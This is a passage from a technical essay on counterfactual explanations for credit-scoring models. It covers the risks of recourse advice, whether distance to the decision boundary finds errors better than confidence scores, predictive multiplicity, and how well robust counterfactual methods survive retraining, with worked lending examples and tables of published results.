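The advice also doesn't account for the rest of a person's life. An applicant who needs a new job for its health insurance should probably take it, even if the lender recommends staying in the current one.

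Lenders decide what interest rate to charge as well as whether to approve a loan. A slightly higher income might get A a loan at a high interest rate, while a cheap loan would require paying off much more debt. A letter that mentions only the higher income makes A look close to approval, although A is close only to the expensive loan. Barocas and colleagues worry that lenders could choose to explain how to get the loan that makes them the most money. To give better advice, a lender would need to know about A's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade A's privacy.

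### Approval without a better chance of repaying

A person can follow the advice and get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it. If A transfers some debt to a relative's name but still has to make the payments, the recorded debt falls and the score rises, but A's real chance of repaying remains 0.45. The counterfactual was still valid because it described what would change the model's decision, not what causes repayment.

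In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) use an example from earlier researchers of a classifier that diagnoses Covid from symptoms. Cough drops may change the diagnosis but not the probability of infection. Fokkema and colleagues avoid calling this "gaming" because people may follow a recommendation in good faith and still not improve their real chances.

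They analyse two extremes. In the "compliant" case, people who change their features get the same chances as others who already had those features. In the "defiant" case, their chances do not change. Real cases will often fall between the two.

### How recourse can increase errors

Unsurprisingly, a classifier makes more mistakes when people change only their records. Fokkema and colleagues prove that it can also make more mistakes when people really improve.

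The proof assumes that the classifier is the best possible for the original population and that both kinds of mistake count equally. Refused applicants receive a counterfactual on the decision boundary, where repayment and default are equally likely. Larger changes towards the boundary must take more effort, but otherwise it does not matter how effort is measured or how many people follow the advice, as long as some do.

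Suppose an applicant has a probability p of repaying, where p is below 0.5. Refusing that person is a mistake with probability p. If the person moves to the boundary and the lender approves the loan, the probability of a mistake becomes 0.5 in the compliant case and 1 − p in the defiant case. Both are higher than p. The lender's two applicants show how much difference this makes:

| 100 people like | Wrong refusals without recourse | Defaults after recourse, compliant | Defaults after recourse, defiant |
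|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| B | 8 | 50 | 92 |

Recourse therefore adds 5 or 10 mistakes per 100 people like A, but 42 or 84 per 100 people like B. This result is a much weaker objection to advising people who narrowly missed approval than to advising people who were far from it.

Fokkema and colleagues also give an example with two equally large groups, one for each outcome. Without recourse, the best classifier refuses half of all people and makes errors on roughly 12 per cent of the total. If everyone it refuses moves to the boundary and their chances really improve, half of their approvals are mistaken, and the overall error rate rises to about 31 per cent. If they move but their chances stay the same, the error rate rises to 50 per cent, because the classifier now approves everybody.

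More mistakes do not necessarily mean that anyone is worse off. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 1. Lending to 100 people on the boundary earns 50 and loses 50 on average, so the lender does no worse than if it had refused them all, and 50 people get loans that they repay. Whether the applicants benefit overall depends on how much a loan helps those who repay and how much a default harms those who do not. Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful when it raises the error rate, and leave to future work the cases where lenders and applicants have different interests. In the defiant case the lender does lose money, 10 for every 100 loans to people like A.

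The result also depends on the lender telling applicants only how to reach the boundary. If it told them how to reach a 0.90 chance of repaying and they actually reached it, 10 in 100 would default, far fewer than the 45 wrong refusals among people like A and slightly more than the 8 among people like B. But the advice would be harder to follow.

A lender that expects everyone within 0.08 of the boundary to follow its advice can move the boundary by 0.08 in advance, which raises the required score from 0 to 0.2. Applicants who score between 0 and 0.2 would have received a loan immediately under the old rule. Now they get a refusal and a letter, and receive the loan only after following the advice. If following it really makes them more likely to repay, the lender makes fewer mistakes than before. If not, Fokkema and colleagues show that the same people end up with loans and the error rate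 is the same as without recourse, so the applicants' extra effort achieves nothing.

Fokkema and colleagues also ran experiments on real datasets, assuming that recourse really improved people's chances. Errors still usually increased. On census data, with Wachter and colleagues' method for finding counterfactuals, recourse raised the error rate of a logistic regression from 21 to 30 per cent but lowered that of gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, from 15 to 5 per cent. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that the exceptions may come from classifiers that are not much better than guessing for people who are refused. No real people followed any advice in these experiments. The probabilities of each outcome after recourse came from a separate model, trained on data set aside for the purpose, so the results only show what could happen to borrowers.

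### A refusal with no close flip

Companies can use the same kind of evidence to defend their decisions. In Scher and Trügler's example, an insurer wants to use an "even if" explanation to show a rejected customer that slightly different data would not have mattered. Scher and Trügler suggest that the insurer could test every decision in advance and send the less stable ones to a person, partly to avoid liability.

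This defence is a good answer to a complaint about small errors. For example, measurement errors of up to 0.15 in income and 0.05 in debt could have changed A's refusal but not B's. The defence does not answer a claim that the file belongs to somebody else, because such an error can be any size. It also does not show that B would have defaulted, since 8 in 100 people like B would have repaid.

The company also decides what counts as "slightly different". If the lender assumed that neither income nor debt could be off by more than 0.05, the score could change by at most 2(0.05) + 1.5(0.05) = 0.175. A is 0.2 short, so the lender could describe even A's refusal as stable. A customer given this defence should ask which errors the company tested and why it chose those limits.

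A lender cannot answer the complaint that a rule is unfair by showing that the decision is stable. If the lender deducted 3.3 points for being born abroad instead of 1, E's score would be −2.5, as far from the threshold as B's. Small changes to E's income or debt would not change the decision, so the refusal would look more secure. The lender would still have to justify the deduction itself.

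## Whether distance catches errors better than a confidence score

Suppose the lender can pay a loan officer to check one decision in ten and wants to catch as many errors as possible. It could send the cases with the closest counterfactuals or those with the lowest confidence scores. The lender already has the model's probabilities, so searching for counterfactuals is worthwhile only if they help the officer find more errors than the probabilities do.

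### Counting the errors found

Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. The officer reviews the first 100 decisions in a ranking and finds that 30 are wrong.

| | Reviewed | Not reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct | 70 | 880 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, here 30 per cent. Recall is the share of all errors that the review finds, here 60 per cent. A random sample of 100 decisions would contain about 5 errors. When the number of reviews is fixed, precision and recall rise and fall together, so the lender can count the errors found.

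Researchers more often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a ranking puts a randomly chosen error ahead of a randomly chosen correct decision, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It does not determine how many errors are in the first 100 cases. In the example, the AUROC could be anything from 0.56 to 0.97, depending on the order of the cases within the reviewed and unreviewed groups.

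*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) warns that the AUROC can look too good when errors are rare. With an AUROC of 0.90, an average of 95 correct decisions would still rank ahead of each error. Average precision, which averages the precision at the position of each error, makes this easier to see because its chance level is the error rate, here 0.05. Another common measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, takes the error rate among the unreviewed cases, here 20 in 900, and averages it over every possible number of reviews, so lower values are better.

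### When the two rankings are identical

For the lender's model, the two lists are the same. The score s is the log-odds of repayment, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. If the lender approves at a probability of t or more, the distance to the boundary is

distance = |logit(p) − logit(t)| / ||w||

At t = 0.5, logit(t) is 0, so the distance is |s|/||w||. The model's confidence in its decision is the larger of p and 1 − p, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−|s|)). Both rise with |s|, since ||w|| is the same for every applicant. The 100 applicants closest to the boundary are therefore the 100 with the lowest confidence scores, and the counterfactual distances add no information beyond those scores.

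At other thresholds the rankings differ, but distance still adds no information to p. With the cautious lender's threshold of 0.90, distance ranks a refused applicant at 0.89 first, an approved applicant at 0.91 second and a refused applicant at 0.50 last. If the probabilities are calibrated, these decisions have an 89, 9 and 50 per cent chance of being wrong, so the last two are in the wrong order. Ranking by confidence, like sorting by entropy, wrongly puts the applicant at 0.50 first. The lender should rank by the probability that its decision is wrong, which is p for a refusal and 1 − p for an approval.

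In a nonlinear model, the distance also depends on how steeply the score changes near the case. Two cases with the same score of 2.2 but local slopes of 2.5 and 10 have distances of roughly 0.88 and 0.22. Distance therefore distinguishes cases with the same score, but this helps to find errors only if the steeper case is more likely to be wrong.

Even in neural networks, the two rankings can be very similar. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared distance with the logit margin, the gap between a network's two highest raw outputs before softmax, in 32 image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. In 30 of them the rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the two measures put at least 84 per cent of pairs of images in the same order. The other two had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. Ngnawé and colleagues wanted a quick way to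 find images that are easy to attack, not errors. They point out that you cannot tell from an image's vulnerability whether its prediction is wrong, because a vulnerable image may lie on either side of the boundary.

### What the flip-point experiments compared

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary concluded that distance to a flip point is a much more reliable measure of confidence than the softmax score. But the softmax score was a weak baseline, because they trained each network until it classified every training example correctly. Such networks often give nearly every prediction a very high score, as theirs did in the breast cancer test.

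These scores would badly mislead anyone who read them as probabilities, but sorting predictions from the lowest score to the highest might still put the errors first. That would happen if most mistakes scored 98 per cent and most correct predictions scored 99.9 per cent. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes an image classifier with an average confidence of 98.1 per cent but an accuracy of only 92.4 per cent. Ranking its predictions by softmax still gave an AUROC of 0.923. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared the ranges of the scores and the shares above a cut-off, but did not count how many errors each ranking would find in a fixed number of reviews.

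Their comparison on handwritten digits included correct classifications of both training images and new ones, but all the mistakes were on new images. Training may have pushed the boundary away from the training images and so widened the gap in distance between correct and incorrect predictions. The effect was small in the breast cancer data, where the average distance of correct predictions was 0.106 for training cases and 0.103 for new ones.

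Softmax probabilities lose some information because they level off quickly away from the boundary, so easy and moderately difficult cases can get almost the same score (*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, 2026). The logit margin does not level off, and the network already computes it, so it would have been a fairer baseline than softmax.

Calibrating the confidence score would not necessarily have made it better at catching errors. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw outputs by the same number. With two classes, this leaves the ranking of predictions by confidence unchanged, and with more classes it usually changes the ranking little. Averaging several models can change it much more. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that averaging may worsen calibration but improve error detection,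 because it weakens confident mistakes that only one of the models makes.

The flip-point experiments show that distance is more informative than a raw softmax score read as a probability. They do not establish whether distance finds more errors than the logit margin or an ensemble of models.

### Distance and softmax on the same network

Yan and Weng (2025) ran a more direct test in *RAT*. To estimate an image's distance to the boundary, they worked out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the predicted class less likely. They then shifted every pixel in its own direction by the same amount, doubled that amount until the prediction changed, and used repeated halving to narrow down the point where it changed.

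They also developed a training method, RAT, that pushes correctly classified images away from the boundary and pulls misclassified ones towards it. These are the AUROCs for distance and softmax on the same RAT-trained networks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Network | Distance | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
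| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 0.959 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.948 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28 | 0.893 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.847 | 0.868 |

Distance was better on the easiest task and worse on the hardest. On CIFAR-100, softmax had a slightly higher AUROC, but distance did slightly better on the risk-coverage measure. Yan and Weng say their method beat every confidence score they tested, but they compared RAT-trained networks with ordinary ones. RAT training also raised softmax's AUROC on CIFAR-10, from 0.898 to 0.937 for WideResNet-28.

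More careful searches for the boundary helped a little. On CIFAR-10, a stronger attack raised the AUROC for distance from 0.959 to 0.965, but processed only 9 images a second, compared with 952 for softmax. A rough linear estimate reached 0.957 at 825 images a second. When Yan and Weng looked only at high-confidence predictions, where softmax scores level off, distance also lost less accuracy than the other measures.

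This is the best evidence that distance can find errors that softmax misses, but it comes from small photographs and specially trained networks. Yan and Weng did not test groups of models. Their results also show that the same distance can mean different things in different networks. In a smaller network, adversarial training almost quadrupled the median distance for correct predictions and tripled it for errors, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.83.

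### Whether a prediction survives small changes

The closest counterfactual may be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the probability that ordinary noise changes a decision might be a better guide to errors than distance. Kalita and Singh (2026) tested a similar idea in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They altered each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it by two degrees or compressing it, and combined the share of predictions that stayed the same with the average change in confidence.

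On clean images, this stability score did worse than softmax. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, its average AUROC was 0.819, against 0.876 for softmax with or without temperature scaling, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. It also scored lower than small ensembles in all 36 comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.854. The members of each ensemble shared all but the last layer of the network, and the ensembles did hardly better than a single classifier, so they were not a very strong baseline.

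Kalita and Singh also prove that such a measure is redundant if, among images with identical raw outputs, how far small alterations move those outputs is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. In that case, no use of stability can rank errors better than the best use of the original outputs alone. To test this condition, they sorted images into ten groups by logit margin and checked whether the movement separated right from wrong predictions within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

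Distance to the boundary can add information to a confidence score only if errors are closer to the boundary than correct predictions with the same outputs. Yan and Weng's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that they sometimes are.

Stability was more useful when the confidence scores were distorted. On images with added noise, it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring was the most informative alteration because it removes some of the noise, which exposes predictions that depended on it. But a combined score that Kalita and Singh trained only on clean images gained just 0.009 on noisy ones, compared with 0.13 when they trained it on labelled examples of the same noise. A lender would have to know how its data was distorted to get most of this benefit.

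### Comparing a case with real examples

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, measured distance to real examples instead of to the model's boundary. They first remove the most isolated training examples in each class, since these may be outliers. The trust score of a prediction is then

distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

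Suppose the lender refuses someone whose finances are 0.5 from the nearest past customer who defaulted and 0.2 from the nearest one who repaid. The trust score is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A score below 1 means the case is closer to another class than to the predicted one, which is a reason to check the decision.

Unlike the distance to a counterfactual, this ratio uses known outcomes, which the model may have predicted badly. Trust scores can therefore flag a case that is far from a misplaced boundary but surrounded by customers whose outcomes contradict the decision.

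Jiang and colleagues found that trust scores identified correct predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence when the data had a small or moderate number of features, but did less well when there were many. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. Even the best possible classifier will often be wrong about people like applicant C, 45 per cent of whom repay, so the proof does not guarantee that trust scores find errors.

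Later results on images were less favourable. In *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) describe the advantage over softmax on CIFAR-10 as negligible. *ShiftGuard* tested a related measure, the distance from an image's internal features to the average features of its predicted class. This measure had an AUROC of 0.822, against 0.923 for softmax. Adding it to a combination of confidence and entropy made error detection worse.

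### Changing the model instead of the input

Prabhushankar and AlRegib's own measure, GradTrust, uses counterfactual labels without changing the image. It takes the ten highest-scoring rival classes and calculates how the weights in the network's last layer would have to change to favour them. It then divides the largest variance in these changes by the average of the others. A higher result means the network would need a larger change to predict a rival, so the prediction is more trustworthy.

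One test compared GradTrust with eight other measures on 50,000 ImageNet images and 14 networks. The other measures included softmax, the margin between the top two classes, and repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. The main result is the area under a curve of accuracy at different levels of trust, where a larger area is better. For ResNet-18, the areas were 91.8 for GradTrust, 83.9 for the margin and 79.0 for softmax. GradTrust had the largest area on nine networks. The margin did better than GradTrust on the other five, which were all among the seven most accurate networks.

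Some of these areas seem too large to be averages over equal shares of the images. AlexNet classifies only about 57 per cent of ImageNet correctly, so even a perfect ranking would average about 89 per cent, but GradTrust's area is 92.1. The curves may give extra weight to some parts of the ranking, so they do not show how many more errors people would find by reviewing a fixed number of images.

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, made a comparison that is easier to interpret. They measured how far they could alter a model's internal probabilities before its prediction changed, and compared this with six measures of uncertainty, three of which used groups of ten models trained on resampled data. They judged each measure by the model's accuracy on the remaining cases as they rejected more of the least reliable ones.

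On 14 datasets, the better of the two robustness measures came first on six with one kind of model and on seven with another. With only 50 training examples and a fifth of the feature values corrupted, it came first on nine with the first kind of model. The results were unpredictable, as two credit datasets show. With a naive Bayes classifier, the robustness measure scored higher on German credit data (0.878 to 0.871) and lower on Australian data (0.882 to 0.923). With generative forests, a relative of random forests, both results reversed.

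These are close to the strongest baselines in any of the experiments, and robustness compared well with them. But this was robustness to changes in the model, which the distance to an applicant's closest counterfactual does not measure.

### Confident predictions that depend on one feature

Even a high-confidence prediction far from the boundary can depend almost entirely on one piece of information. Suppose the lender approves one applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 0.5, and another with an income of 1.25 and a debt of −0.5. Both have a score of 3.25, a 0.96 probability of repaying and a distance of 1.3 from the boundary, so neither confidence nor distance distinguishes them. If their income figures went missing and the lender used the average instead, the first applicant's score would drop to −0.75 and the lender would refuse them, while the second would still score 0.75 and be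 approved.

In *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) look for predictions like the one about the first applicant. Their program replaces each group of related features with a neutral value and measures how much the prediction weakens. It then removes the groups one after another, starting with the most influential, and records when the prediction changes and how quickly its support falls. It also weakens the features gradually to find the smallest reduction that changes the prediction. The program combines these results into a single fragility score.

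The test of the fragility score covered seven datasets, including three on credit, and several kinds of model. It included only predictions with at least 90 per cent confidence. A prediction counted as brittle if random masking, dropout or noise either changed it or reduced its margin by at least half. The fragility score had an average AUROC of 0.915, against 0.510 for the best confidence-type score and 0.434 for softmax. When 20 per cent of cases could be reviewed, the fragility score found 88.9 per cent of the brittle ones, while confidence-type scores found 32 to 37 per cent.

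These large differences are in how well the scores detect brittle predictions, and a brittle prediction can be correct, as both loans in the example probably are. The fragility score and the definition of brittleness both depend on what happens when information is lost, although Cenacchi and colleagues used a different kind of loss for each. Softmax was also at a disadvantage because they had already excluded every prediction with low confidence. In a more realistic test, using fields that were actually missing or unknown, the fragility score's AUROC fell to 0.812, still well above the 0.541 of the best confidence-type score. A lender that often loses income data could use the fragility score to decide which files to protect, but it would need other evidence to decide which loans were mistakes.

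### Errors far from the boundary

Some errors are far from any boundary, so ranking by distance puts them near the end of the list. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggested looking for such errors in training data, but did not test the idea. These errors can have quite different causes.

Sometimes a correct prediction is counted as an error because the recorded outcome is wrong. Prabhushankar and AlRegib show an ImageNet image that a network classified with high confidence and a high GradTrust score, but that counted as misclassified because its official label was incorrect. A distance measure that ranks such a case as least likely to be an error is correct but will score lower in the test.

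An unfamiliar input can be far from the boundary because the model has extrapolated. The applicant with an income eight standard deviations above average was 5.2 from the boundary, although the lender had never had a similar customer. A trust score might do better here. If the nearest customer who repaid was 6 away and the nearest who defaulted was 7 away, the score would be 7/6, or about 1.17, which is weak support for an approval.

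The boundary can also be in the wrong place. Kalita and Singh studied networks that classify retinal scans. Drusen, a kind of deposit under the retina, appeared in 8 per cent of the training scans but 25 per cent of the test scans. One network recognised just 12 per cent of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions about them were as stable as its other predictions. Correcting for the different mix of classes raised the share of drusen scans that the networks recognised, on average, from 14 to 53 per cent.

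They then deliberately produced the same problem by removing 98 per cent of the training photographs for two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The network's recall for those classes fell from 77 to 9 per cent, but on average 82 per cent of the mild alterations still left its predictions for them unchanged, down from 87 per cent. In the lender's case, a large and unjustified deduction for being born abroad would put applicants far below the threshold, so the officer would see them last, if at all.

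Catching almost every error by distance requires flagging many correct predictions for review. In Yan and Weng's best CIFAR-10 results, finding 95 per cent of errors meant flagging 13.7 per cent of correct predictions. For 1,000 images, that is about 134 false alarms to find 23 errors. On ImageNet, finding 95 per cent of errors meant flagging 53 per cent of correct predictions by distance and 47 per cent by softmax.

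The lender could instead reserve some reviews for a random sample of confident decisions. In the table at the start, only about 1 in 45 of the unreviewed decisions is wrong, so ten random checks would usually find no errors. Over several months, though, these checks would show how often confident decisions are wrong and whether the errors are concentrated in one group.

### A comparison that would settle the question

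None of these experiments ranks the same ordinary model's errors by distance, by a calibrated probability of error and by the uncertainty of several independently trained models. A good test would use all three rankings on lending or medical data, where people might receive counterfactual explanations. The researchers would have to choose the distance scale before seeing the errors and use a search that reliably finds the closest counterfactual. They would also need to include thresholds other than 0.5 and some data from a later period or with realistic measurement errors.

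For the group of models, the natural baseline is total uncertainty, with the aleatoric and epistemic parts combined. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) proves that this baseline gives the best expected results, judged by the model's own predictions, when a system rejects its least certain cases first.

The researchers should count the errors found when an officer reviews 5, 10 or 20 per cent of cases. They should also use separate data to train a simple model that predicts errors from the probability and the total uncertainty, then add distance to see whether the model finds more errors. Kalita and Singh ran this test with the stability of clean images instead of distance, and the AUROC rose by only 0.001. If distance did no better, a loan officer who already knew that A had a 0.45 chance of repaying would have no more reason to doubt the refusal after learning that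 A was only 0.08 from the boundary.

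## Whether the changed decision survives a change of model

A loan officer who cannot tell whether A's refusal was a mistake may still want to know whether it depended on which model the lender happened to train. Lenders retrain their models as new records come in, and training a neural network twice on the same records can produce different models because the starting values are random. If a slightly different model would have approved A, the refusal was partly due to chance. If the new model refuses A's counterfactual, following the advice in A's letter will no longer get A approved.

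### Equally good models that disagree

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define predictive multiplicity as the existence of competing models that make conflicting predictions. A model counts as competing if its error rate on the training data is within a small tolerance of the best model's. They measure it with two numbers, ambiguity and discrepancy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the decision-maker switched to a single competing model.

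Two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so a lender whose model has an error rate of 5 per cent cannot change more than 10 per cent of decisions by switching to an equally accurate model. Less accurate models can disagree about more people. On the COMPAS data, which researchers use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for more than 17 per cent of people. The choice among such models affected the predictions for 44 per cent.

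A small example shows why people near the boundary are usually the likeliest to be among them. Suppose retraining adds a random amount to each of the lender's two weights and to the constant in its score, which is currently 0. The three amounts are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The change in an applicant's score then has a standard deviation of

0.1 × √(1 + income² + debt²)

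A's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across retrained models. A is 0.2 short of the approval threshold, so a retrained model approves A about 2 per cent of the time. B's score has a standard deviation of 0.14, and B is 2.5 short, so retraining practically never changes B's refusal.

The formula also shows why distance is not enough. Someone whose income is 3 standard deviations above average and whose debt is 4.13 standard deviations above average has the same score as A and the same input margin of 0.08. But because these figures are so extreme, small changes in the weights shift the score much more. Its standard deviation across retrained models is 0.52, so a retrained model approves this applicant 35 per cent of the time.

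*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes the same pattern in artificial data. Cases with conflicting predictions tended to be near the boundary or outliers, though outliers far from the boundary were less affected. Members of a minority group were also more likely than the majority to receive conflicting predictions.

The people farthest from a model's decision boundary can even be the most likely to get a different decision from another equally accurate model. In an example from Marx and colleagues, 25 people stand at each corner of a square. In the lender's terms, the people at (0, 1) and (1, 0) repay and those at (0, 0) and (1, 1) default. No straight boundary classifies more than 75 of the 100 correctly, and four different models reach 75. One of them approves everybody except the people at (0, 0). If its boundary runs halfway between that corner and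 the two nearest ones, the people at (1, 1) are three times as far from it as anyone else. Yet this model wrongly approves them, and all three of the other models refuse them. At each other corner, only one of the three changes the decision.

### The original decision and the counterfactual

A model change can affect the decision on A's original application, on A's counterfactual, or on both. Suppose the letter tells A to reach the closest flip point, and the retrained model adds the same amount to every score.

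| Added to every score | A's new score | New score at the flip point | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Approval without any change |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Approval only after following the advice |
| −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | Refusal even after following the advice |

The original decision changes only if the increase is at least 0.2, but any reduction makes the counterfactual fail. If increases and reductions are equally likely, the counterfactual fails half the time.

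The same is true of B's advice, because B's closest flip point also has a score of 0. B's refusal is about as secure as a decision can be, but B's counterfactual is just as fragile as A's. So the failure of a closest counterfactual after retraining is no reason to doubt the original decision. Most of the experiments on changed models tested only whether the counterfactual survived.

### Early evidence that counterfactuals fail

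Pawelczyk and colleagues compared three methods for finding counterfactuals on two credit datasets. Two looked for the smallest change, and the third used a variational autoencoder to find counterfactuals that resembled real applicants. The researchers then checked whether each counterfactual kept its new decision under other models with similar error rates, including models of a different type.

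The counterfactuals that resembled real applicants survived more often in almost every comparison, but they required larger changes. In theory, if the autoencoder reproduced applicants perfectly, the change would be less than twice the smallest possible one. Real autoencoders are imperfect, so the changes are likely to be larger in practice.

One applicant in their data had been 30 to 59 days late with a payment three times and more than 90 days late four times. A method that looks for the smallest change recommended reducing the first number to two but increasing the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to two. The autoencoder method recommended having no late payments at all. Another model might not approve the applicant after the first set of changes, because it removes one late payment but adds two longer ones.

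In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Wang and colleagues found that small differences in training could invalidate most of a neural network's counterfactuals. For each of six datasets, they trained a network, computed counterfactuals, and tested them on 100 networks with different random starting values and another 100 with the original starting values but one fewer training example.

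When the model was retrained from new starting values, 56 per cent of the counterfactuals chosen to minimise straight-line distance failed on German credit data, and 72 per cent failed on Taiwanese credit data. When it was retrained with one training example left out, the failure rates were 36 per cent on the German data and 27 per cent on the Taiwanese data. The highest failure rate for any method was 94 per cent, on seizure data.

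If the boundary moved at random, it would invalidate only about half of the counterfactuals that lie on it. The higher rates probably arise because the search tends to find inputs that one particular network approves but most others would reject.

Moving a counterfactual further past the decision boundary helps it survive a change of model if the model is linear, because there is only one boundary to move away from. It may not help in a neural network, where Black and colleagues proved that moving away from one part of the boundary can bring an input closer to another part. In their experiments, the distance between the original input and its counterfactual explained at most 17 per cent of the variation in failure rates on one dataset and at most 6 per cent on the other five.

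One recommended search starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for inputs where the network is confident and its output does not change steeply. On HELOC, a home equity loan dataset, this search reduced the failure rate to zero, but the average distance for one method rose from 0.11 to 1.71.

Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, attribute these failures to a shortage of data between the classes. Where real examples are scarce, models that fit the data equally well can place the boundary differently, and the closest counterfactual tends to lie in such a region. A counterfactual with little local support, of the kind Gemou and colleagues counted, is therefore a risky target for an applicant.

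### Eight kinds of model change

A lender might retrain its model with another month of records or replace it with a different kind of network. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) point out that researchers had tested each method for robust counterfactuals on model changes they chose themselves, so nobody could compare the published results. Kostrzewa and Zięba ran eight methods through the same tests.

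Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five base networks, differing only in their starting values, on each of four datasets: the Wisconsin breast cancer data, a diabetes dataset, wine quality ratings and HELOC. Every method produced one counterfactual for each selected case with an unfavourable prediction. They then tested these fixed counterfactuals on 25 variants of each base network for each of eight kinds of change, or 1,000 changed models per dataset. No method had access to the changed models when it produced its counterfactuals.

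They also measured how often the changed models disagreed with the base network about the whole test set. These are the averages across the four datasets:

| Change | What Kostrzewa and Zięba did | Test predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Resampled the training data | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Altered the network's width and depth | 4.69% |
| New initialisation | Used different random starting values | 4.57% |
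| Label update | Flipped 1, 5 or 10% of the training labels | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Altered the training settings | 3.10% |
| Data addition | Added records from a reserve | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | Removed 1, 5 or 10% of the records | 1.87% |
| Bounded parameter change | Moved every weight by a small, limited amount | 0.95% |

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee of validity under bounded parameter changes, the type of model change that altered the fewest predictions. One of them, APΔS, kept 94 per cent of its counterfactuals valid under such changes on the breast cancer data, but only 11 per cent under new initialisations and 16 per cent under new architectures. Wachter and colleagues' method, which does not account for model changes, kept 96 per cent valid under bounded changes and 50 per cent under new initialisations.

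The next table gives survival rates on two of the datasets, averaged over all eight changes. Distance is the average change per feature, measured in units of that feature's typical spread.

| Method | How it prepares for a new model | Breast cancer: survived | Distance | HELOC: survived | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | No preparation | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbour | No preparation; uses a real example | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
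| APΔS | Tests random small parameter changes | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| RBR | Allows for shifts in the nearby data | 77.1% | 1.10 | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| ROAR-LIME | Allows for shifts in a local linear model | 94.9% | 1.23 | 92.7% | 0.48 |
| BetaRCE | Tests 32 retrained models | 97.0% | 1.86 | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | Covers all parameter changes up to a limit | 98.5% | 1.57 | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced | Requires stable predictions nearby | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |
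| RobX, strict | Requires very stable predictions nearby | 100.0% | 2.62 | 100.0% | 1.37 |

At least 99.4 per cent of RobX's counterfactuals survived in every combination of dataset and model change. The figure was at least 95 per cent for RNCE and above 91 per cent for BetaRCE. These methods' counterfactuals also required some of the largest changes to the input. On HELOC, the strict version of RobX required over 40 per cent more change than the balanced version, whose counterfactuals already survived practically every time.

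A counterfactual's distance from the original case did not determine whether it survived a change of model. On HELOC, APΔS's counterfactuals were closer to the original cases than Wachter and colleagues' and survived far more often. The nearest-neighbour method's counterfactuals were about as far away as those of the robust methods but were 12 to 18 points less robust on three of the four datasets.

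These survival rates leave out counterfactuals that failed from the start. On the wine data, only 72.8 per cent of the counterfactuals ROAR-LIME produced were valid for the base network, and 93.1 per cent of those survived the change of model. Therefore, 67.8 per cent of all the counterfactuals it produced worked both before and after the change.

A fragile counterfactual does not imply a fragile decision. New initialisations changed fewer than 1 in 20 test predictions on average, but invalidated half of the Wachter counterfactuals on the breast cancer data. However, the disagreement figures cover the whole test set, including cases far from any boundary, so the decision for a case like A would probably change more often than 1 time in 20.

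The experiments used only numerical data and small neural networks, and treated every feature as changeable. Real applicants cannot change some features, so they could be unable to make the changes that the safest counterfactuals require.

### How RobX finds a safer counterfactual

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) introduced RobX for models that combine many decision trees, but RobX needs only a model's predictions and some training data. It starts from a counterfactual that another method found. For A, this could be the closest flip point, with an income of −0.036 and a debt of −0.048.

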